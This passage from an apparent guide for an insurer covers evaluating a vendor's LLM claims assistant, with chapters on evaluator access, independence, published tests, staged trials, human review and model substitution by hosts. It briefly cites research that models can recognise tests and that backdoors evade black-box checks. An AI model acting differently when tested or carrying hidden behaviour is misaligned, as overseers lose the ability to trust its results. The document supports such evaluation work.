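The list of exclusions deserves as much attention as the findings. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, warns in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The reason for each exclusion also matters. The insurer can ignore the exclusion of voice calls if its product has none. If the evaluator didn't test the claims lookup because the vendor refused access, the insurer has learned something about the vendor and still needs the test.

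*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that developers need to keep their systems private and evaluators need to keep their unused test questions private. With a hosted model, every test question passes through the vendor's software and the developer's servers, and either firm may keep a copy. The contract should forbid the vendor from using these questions to tune the product.

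The developer's safeguards can also distort the results. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, which reviews the policies of seven major AI companies, reports that many block certain requests and can restrict users' accounts. If a developer restricted the evaluator's account after 50 attacks, the next 500 would all fail, and a careless evaluator would count them as attacks the assistant had resisted. The evaluator should record what stopped each attack: the model, the developer's filters, the vendor's filters or an account limit.

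### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do with the model, what information it receives and how long it has. The paper combines these parts into three levels and links the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

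| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning and the option to switch filters off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt and tools, statements about the developer's own tests, and details of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, the probabilities of output words and the responses of filters | Also the configuration of tools and data access, and a detailed description of test methods | At least 20 working days |
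| AL3 | White-box: also the model's internal calculations and direct access to filters | Also the contents of the training data, the design of the software around the model, and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Deeper access lets an evaluator use better methods. With black-box access, it has to ask the same question repeatedly to estimate how often the model gives a certain answer. With the output probabilities, it can estimate the rate more precisely from fewer runs. With white-box access, it can examine the model's internals for signs of behaviour that never appeared in the test. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors and some ways around a model's safeguards.

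Charnock and colleagues wrote the access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, basing them on public information about what developers already allow. In practice, evaluators often got less access than these levels describe. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had one week. Charnock and colleagues consider one to three weeks enough to find obvious weaknesses but usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones. As of January 2026, they had also found no case in which outside evaluators received white-box access to a closed model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some evaluators work inside their companies, but those evaluators don't test other vendors' products.

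The vendor of the claims assistant can't provide even AL1 in full, because it has no version of the model without safety training and doesn't know what was in the training data. Yet it can provide the information about the software around the model that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3, because it wrote that software. What else the vendor can open depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight:

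| What an evaluator may want | With a hosted model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tools, document search, vendor's filters and traces | The vendor can provide it | The vendor can provide it |
| Output probabilities and sampling settings | Only if the developer's service offers them | The vendor can provide them |
| Weights and internal calculations | Only the developer can provide them | The vendor can provide them |
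| Training data | Only the developer can provide it | Only the developer can provide it |
| Full reports of the developer's tests | Only the developer can release them | Only the developer can release them |

A vendor may describe its product as "fully open to evaluators" when it means only the first row. An insurer that accepts this description may believe someone has examined the model.

How much the missing access matters depends on the risk. To find out whether the assistant can open another customer's claim, the evaluator mainly needs the code that controls the claims lookup. If that code blocks every such request, the model cannot override it, so access to the weights would add little.

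Access to the model matters more when looking for hidden behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that because models can recognise tests, evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. A description of the application layer can't replace that access. Charnock and colleagues note that some weaknesses are very hard to find through black-box access, even with full information about the training data. The evaluator should therefore list hidden behaviour in the model among its exclusions.

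The vendor may worry about showing outsiders its code. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, access only to the files each person needs, a log of what each person opened, and confidentiality agreements. A vendor that rejects all of these probably has concerns besides secrecy.

### Stanford's test of legal research tools

Legal research was one of the first fields where outsiders checked vendors' claims about finished AI products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, a company owned by Thomson Reuters, said its assistant did not make up facts. Both companies relied largely on language models from other developers. Their tools searched a legal database and gave the model relevant passages, much as the claims assistant searches policy wordings.

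*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools with more than 200 questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't later drop any that gave inconvenient results. The set included ordinary research questions, questions whose answers depended on the place or date, requests for simple facts, and questions that contained a false assumption.

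The researchers reviewed the answers by hand. They classed an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, failed to address the question or gave no proper citation for its factual claims. The results were approximately as follows:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
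|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | More than 60% | 17% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three products. Document search therefore seemed to help, but it didn't come close to eliminating false answers. The table also shows that the hallucination rate alone isn't enough to judge a product. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left most questions without a complete answer.

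The insurer can base test cases on the individual errors. Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph about deadlines and attributed it to the federal bankruptcy rules. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken belief about how Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had voted on same-sex marriage, then added more false information. A policyholder might similarly ask, "Why doesn't my policy cover burst pipes?" when the policy does cover them. The assistant should correct the mistake rather than invent a reason.

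Both vendors objected. LexisNexis replied that its advertised promise covered the linked citations, not every statement in an answer. A linked citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence beside it, so the promise could be accurate even when a lawyer received a false answer. Magesh and colleagues had criticised vendors for leaving "hallucination" undefined.

Thomson Reuters replied that Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which used questions like those its customers ask. That figure and the researchers' 42% could both be right. Suppose a tool answers 95% of routine questions and 40% of difficult ones correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 89.5% if 10% of the questions were difficult, and 40% if all of them were. The Stanford questions were meant to expose weaknesses, so the error rates on them aren't an estimate of how often a typical lawyer would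 receive a false answer. Outsiders couldn't check the 90% figure, because Thomson Reuters did not publish its test.

The study also shows how vendors can limit independent testing by controlling access. The first version covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and critics said the researchers had tested the wrong one. The researchers answered that the company had refused them access to Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the June 2024 version added the results. An insurer about to sign a contract is in a much stronger position to demand access than a university.

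### Later tests in law and health care

The Stanford figures are now out of date, because the vendors have had more than two years to replace their models and improve their searches. In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a broader test of legal tools. Law firms supplied the questions, and lawyers did the same tasks for comparison. Harvey, which builds its assistant on other firms' models, scored 94.8% on questions about documents, compared with 70.1% for the lawyers. On redlining (marking changes to a contract), the lawyers scored 79.7% and the best AI tool 65.0%. A buyer that knew only Harvey's best score might have used it for tasks that lawyers do better.

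Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew before publication. This biases the averages upward, because a vendor that expects a poor result can opt out. The insurer should treat a missing product as untested, but can reasonably ask why the vendor withdrew.

In October 2025, Vals AI published the results of a legal research test with about 200 questions. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT was roughly level with the specialist tools at about 80%, but the specialist tools cited better sources. These results give buyers a reason to ask what a vendor's application layer adds to a general chatbot.

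These scores are much better than most of Stanford's, but they don't measure how much the same products have improved. Vals AI used different questions and a different scoring system, and its October report didn't include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool. A law firm that wants to buy either one still needs a current test of it.

In February 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health in Nature Medicine. OpenAI makes both the model and the product, but the researchers had only an ordinary user's access. Clinicians wrote 60 medical scenarios, and the team presented each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases, but it did better on cases of medium urgency.

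OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product, much as Thomson Reuters had objected to the Stanford questions. The objection limits how far the 52% applies to health conversations in general, but in an emergency even a rare error can kill someone. The 960 answers are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from 60 scenarios and only some of those were emergencies. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the figure may no longer apply.

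For the insurer, the test's design is more useful than its figures. The evaluator could write 60 claims scenarios and vary details that shouldn't change the answer, such as the policyholder's name, spelling or mood. In one scenario, a landlord could call a collapsed ceiling "a bit of damp", to test whether the assistant still recognises an urgent claim.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

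On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

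Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on assessors' work. Schellman would probably meet such requirements more easily than a new competitor. Desai also praises the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review, and Schellman is an accredited AIUC-1 auditor. Even so, the criticism is correct that the accord leaves these requirements undefined.

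The accord matters less to the insurer than its name suggests, because it covers developers' controls over their models, not the products vendors build on them.

Proposals to fill the gap differ on whether to accredit evaluators now. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting their firms. It favours certifying professionals, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need. It considers the other two premature, partly because certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on the best methods when they don't. The roadmap also acknowledges that buyers can't easily judge the existing qualifications, and that no body accredited by the UK's national accreditation service issues them.

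The UK has therefore not given the insurer a list of approved evaluators. The roadmap dates from September 2025, and the government website now labels it a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so its plans may have changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a report on turning AI assurance into a profession, similarly describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

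The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each. Auditors would have little reason to please the companies, which could neither choose nor reward them. Accreditation alone would not remove the incentive to please companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

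*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors. To reduce conflicts of interest, it proposes disclosing financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Its four assurance levels indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, though the paper accepts that this isn't yet feasible. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they too have an interest in more auditing.

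Other writers doubt that qualifications and access are enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT)'s *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In a companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, CDT accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest, but adds that even experts struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' access to AI companies produces useful results.

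CDT's warning applies most directly to the insurer. An accredited, well-paid evaluator with access to every log could still ask 600 questions that no policyholder would ask. Accreditation would help exclude incompetent firms, but the insurer would still have to judge the test.

Rules on independence can also have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, covers evaluators who work inside leading AI companies. It says those companies should not own or govern an evaluation organisation, have other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings, and that the evaluator should keep full editorial control.

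In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several loopholes in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling the evaluator, and an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the assessment. The argument shows what the rules would allow, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a report for such reasons.

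Before work begins, the insurer can turn the list into questions for each person on the evaluation team, covering jobs and consulting for the vendor or developer in the past two years, current job talks, shares, close relatives at either firm and the evaluator's sources of funding. An evaluator that also sells the vendor its annual SOC 2 audit has a reason to keep that customer happy. The insurer is well placed to avoid such conflicts because it wants to know about faults before it signs and can hire someone the vendor has never paid. The insurer's project manager may still hope for a favorable result, so the evaluator should report to someone else, such as the head of risk.

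### Cost, expertise and ageing

An outside evaluator who charges €200 an hour and works 200 hours would cost €40,000, or 40% of the assistant's annual price of €100,000. A fault that misinformed customers in 1% of conversations would cost the insurer about €900,000 after the vendor had paid its share. The fee is therefore worth paying if the evaluator has more than about a 4% chance of finding a fault like this that the insurer's own tests missed.

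A small broker with 2,000 conversations a year would lose only about €10,000 from the same fault, so it shouldn't pay €40,000 for a test to find it. It could ask the vendor's other customers to share the cost. One evaluator could test the parts they all use, such as the claims lookup and the defences against hidden instructions, and each customer could test the assistant on its own documents.

A second objection is that evaluators don't know the buyer's business. A specialist in attacks on AI may not notice that an answer confuses a burst pipe with a gradual leak. Desai similarly argues that neither technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, nor assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, are automatically qualified to assess everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations without enough expertise subcontract or form groups. The insurer can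 lend the evaluator two claims handlers to write answer keys, as deployers in Singapore's pilot drew on their own experts, but the evaluator should choose the cases and make the final judgement so that the result is not just the insurer's own opinion.

Reports also age quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for similar reasons that evaluation should be continuing rather than a series of isolated tests, and contend that US law on public purchasing already supports this. Ho also worked on the Stanford study, whose figures show how soon a careful test can become out of date.

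This justifies limiting how long the insurer relies on a report, but not skipping the evaluation. The evaluator can state in the report that the findings lapse after six months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool or starts accepting new kinds of documents. A repeat should cost less than the first evaluation. If setting up the test copy, learning the policies and building the grading system took 120 of the original 200 hours, a repeat with new cases might take 80 hours and cost €16,000.

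## Trial use before full release

A trial tests the product on whatever real customers send, whereas an acceptance test or outside evaluation uses questions someone has chosen. Real staff also decide what to do with the product's answers. A trial can therefore reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but it can also harm people if the product doesn't work. Careful buyers start with a trial that exposes nobody to harm and then increase the exposure in steps.

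### From silent running to staged release

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the product runs alongside the existing work but nobody acts on its output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses because an organisation can check accuracy and safety without endangering patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in the UK's National Health Service in which the tool's output was hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. The team later reviewed the output and used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

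Silent trials work better for tools that read X-rays than for tools that hold conversations. The insurer can compare the assistant's first reply with the one its staff sent, but the customer's next message responds to the staff's reply. If the assistant would have asked a different question, the insurer can't know how the customer would have answered, so it can only judge each reply against the conversation so far.

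Developers can also use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests this approach on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, mostly with ChatGPT users' conversations. Those experiments did not include traffic from the API, which vendors' software uses to call the models, so forecasts based on them may not fit a claims assistant. The insurer would need to use its own past chats.

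After a silent trial, a small group can use the product with a person checking every output. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that such a pilot include explicit human approval, limited privileges for the software and a tested fallback. The buyer must also decide how many outputs to grade formally. In the pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI note-taker for 7,545 notes over two months and formally evaluated 356 (4.7%). A buyer that grades only a sample should choose it at random, because reviewers may otherwise pick the most memorable cases.

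In a controlled comparison, the buyer gives the product to some staff or customers and withholds it from others, preferably at random. Without a comparison group, an insurer that released its assistant after a stormy winter might credit the assistant with a fall in complaints that better weather caused. In a staged release, the buyer gradually increases the share of users who get the product and decides in advance which results would halt the release.

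### Two trials in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, worked with its medical-records supplier to build AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal, which warns of a serious problem, but can ignore the advice. Penda randomly gave about half of 106 clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. For the others it ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups across 39,849 visits.

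Penda had tested the tool extensively, but the first month of real use exposed problems its tests had missed. Staff who sat in on consultations found that responses were arriving too late, partly because many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when advice was of little use. Clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left the flagged problems unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't. Penda then coached clinicians and gave each one feedback on their record, and unresolved alerts fell substantially.

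Independent doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The measured improvements were larger when language models graded the visits, which is another reason to check an LLM judge against people. The doctors rated the visits from written notes, so better note-keeping may explain part of the difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits.

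In a second trial, which looked mainly at patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

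Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of patients in the other group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and suffering a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

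A buyer who saw only that the notes had improved might have expected a clear benefit to patients. The insurer could make the same mistake if it graded the assistant's replies without checking whether customers had to call again or missed a payment.

Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they attributed to the tool, but they warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The team also found that a configuration error had briefly given some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. An insurer running a comparison should check its logs to see who actually got the assistant.

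### Time saved and time lost

Doctors have also tried software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at UCLA Health in which researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX, a rival called Nabla or their usual way of working. Microsoft built DAX partly on OpenAI's models. In the trial, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the group working as usual, while DAX made no significant difference. The trial covered 72,000 patient encounters, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

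*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that doctors' well-being scores improved with both products and that DAX also reduced their reported workload. The doctors knew whether they had a tool, which may have influenced their answers.

Another trial introduced a note-taking tool to clinicians in stages, using a stepped-wedge design. Each group starts at a different, randomly chosen time, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with no loss of note quality. The design would suit an insurer that wants all its call-centre teams to have the assistant eventually.

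Drafting replies has been less successful. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of their AI-drafted replies. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that doctors could spend their energy fixing the AI's mistakes. It also reports that adapting drafts to each doctor's writing style reduced editing by 26%.

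The insurer should therefore count the time staff spend on drafts they reject. Suppose a reply takes five minutes to write and a draft takes one minute to read. If staff can use only 20 of every 100 drafts, they spend 100 minutes reading and avoid 100 minutes of writing, so they save no time.

### Whether a human reviewer makes the product safe

Human reviewers can miss serious errors, though vendors often say their product is safe because a person reviews each output. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, including one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds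 of the faulty drafts, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%. For inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 80% to 20%.

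Training doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. Warnings about particular answers may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some of the 72 doctors saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each suggestion by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

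Reviewers catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of speech-based note-taking, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six doctors removed a description of procedures that never took place, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

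These experiments are small, and some used invented cases, so the insurer cannot adopt a catch rate from any of them. Biro and colleagues also put errors in 22% of the drafts. A good product would make errors in far fewer, and reviewers may pay less attention when almost every draft is right.

Suppose the assistant gives wrong information in 1% of conversations and reviewers catch a third of the errors. Customers would still receive wrong information in about 0.67% of conversations, or more than 1,300 a year. To meet the insurer's 0.1% limit, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors. The insurer can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in 50 drafts, as long as the software stops those drafts from reaching customers.

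Checking all 550 conversations a day at three minutes each would take 27.5 hours, the work of nearly four full-time staff. If the insurer plans to drop the checks after the trial, it must grade the assistant's original drafts as well as the corrected replies, because the corrected replies show only how well the assistant performs with a reviewer.

### The insurer's trial

After the assistant has passed its acceptance test, the insurer starts with a silent trial of 2,000 conversations. For four weeks, the assistant receives copies of customers' messages to the existing chat service, and staff answer as usual without seeing its replies. The insurer needs to settle the privacy terms before the trial begins, because real customers' details will pass through the vendor's and developer's systems. The lookup tool can read claim records but not change them.

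Claims handlers grade the 2,000 conversations, which takes about 100 hours. They also grade a sample of the staff's own replies without knowing who wrote which. The insurer has decided in advance that any of these results will stop the release:

| What the insurer measures | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|
| Wrong information about cover, limits or deadlines | Six or more conversations |
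| Incomplete answers | 120 or more conversations |
| Another customer's personal data in an answer | One conversation |
| Questions on topics the acceptance test did not cover | More than 10% of conversations |
| Speed in the busiest hour | More than 5% of answers take over ten seconds |

In 2,000 conversations, an assistant exactly at the 0.1% limit for wrong information would make two errors on average, and would make six or more less than 2% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would make six or more about 93% of the time. But five or fewer errors would not prove that the assistant meets the limit, since even no errors would be compatible with a rate of 0.15%. To measure speed, the insurer should send the assistant every message in the busiest hours, including those nobody will grade, because Penda's tool slowed down under heavy use.

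If nothing stops the release, the exposure grows:

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the insurer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Checked drafts | Customers of ten call-centre staff, who check each of 1,000 replies | Whether staff catch errors, and whether drafts save time |
| Controlled comparison | A random 10% of chat customers for eight weeks, about 3,000 conversations | Whether customers contact the insurer again less often than those served by staff |
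| Staged release | 25%, then 50%, then all customers, with at least two weeks at each level | Whether quality and speed hold up as use grows |

The comparison is large enough to detect a useful change in repeat contacts. If 20% of customers normally get in touch again within a week, about 2,600 conversations in each group would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 17%. The comparison is too small for rarer outcomes such as formal complaints, where an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% would require nearly 12,000 conversations in each group.

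At every stage, a named manager should be able to switch the assistant off without asking the vendor, and the insurer should practise doing so. The insurer also has to keep enough call-centre staff to take over, because if it cuts those jobs as soon as the trial begins, it may be unable to stop using the assistant.

Some serious harms would probably not appear in the silent trial. An assistant that reveals a stranger's claim once in 10,000 conversations would cause 20 leaks a year, but 2,000 conversations would have only an 18% chance of including one. Fraudsters can't learn from an assistant that never answers them, so the silent trial also provides little evidence about attacks. Four calm weeks would not show how the assistant performs during a major storm.

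Other harms appear only some time after customers see the replies. A policyholder given the wrong deadline may not discover the mistake until the insurer rejects the claim weeks later. The insurer should follow a sample of customers from the later stages of the trial until their claims close, and check whether the assistant's advice cost any of them money.

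## Checking that the tested model is the one in service

The insurer's trial takes about four months from the first silent conversation to full release. By then a different model may be answering policyholders, and the test results may no longer apply. The vendor may have switched models, the developer may have retired the snapshot, or a hosting firm (which runs models on its servers for others) may have compressed the model or sent some requests to a cheaper one. A server fault can also degrade the answers even when the right model is running.

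The vendor knows when it switches models itself, and its contract can require it to tell the insurer, but it may not know about the other changes.

### Retired and redirected models

A model's name isn't always enough to identify it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, but the model was still called GPT-4o. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

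Dated snapshots should be more stable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change. But a snapshot is available only until its host retires it. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, gives customers two or three weeks' notice before removing most models from its shared service, according to its *Deprecations* policy page. If Together considers a new version an upgrade, it gives three days' notice and then redirects requests for the old model to the new one, so the vendor's software keeps working while still requesting the old model by name.

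In January 2026, Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Together lists this as an upgrade within the same lineage, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls the replacement an entirely different model. The same month, another host, mittwald, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, as martin-helmich recorded on the software site Drupal.org. Customers who did not change their settings began to receive answers from the smaller model.

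A host can also withdraw a snapshot before a buyer has finished testing it. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the firm removed DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 from its shared service on 22 October 2026. If the name gives the release date, the model was less than 12 weeks old, and the insurer's trial would have lasted longer than that. Customers could still rent a dedicated server to run it.

### Compressed models and cheaper substitutes

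The same open-weight model can give noticeably different answers on different hosts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 versions of four Llama models, hosted by nine companies in summer 2024, with the weights Meta had published. Eleven versions gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

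A different distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. The gap between two hosts' answers was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy on coding problems. The paper discloses that Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed, and says that no host saw the results before publication.

Some hosts now publish the precision they use. Together's changelog lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits and a recent DeepSeek model at 8. Some developers release their models in a compressed format, so a 4-bit label doesn't prove that the host has degraded the model. The insurer needs to know whether the version in service has the same precision as the one it tested.

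Routing can be equally open, as with Together's "auto" setting for coding tools, which picks a model for each request. Unofficial resellers are a greater concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three "shadow APIs", which sell indirect access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Of 24 services checked, 11 failed tests of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers.

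These findings cover only three resellers, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed identity check is a reason to suspect substitution but doesn't prove it. An established vendor is unlikely to use such a reseller, but the insurer can easily ask who bills the vendor for the model.

### Serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

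Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's status notices. One fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. An earlier notice covered faults in Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) report that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at the peak.

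Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and blames infrastructure bugs alone for the issues. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and began investigating only late that month. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that commentators pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

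A fixed snapshot would not have protected a buyer, because the faults were in the servers. If the insurer's assistant had used Sonnet 4 and sent one request per conversation, the faults would have affected about 88 of its 550 daily conversations at the peak rate. Many of those answers might still have been right, so a few spot checks could easily have missed the problem.

### How an identity test works

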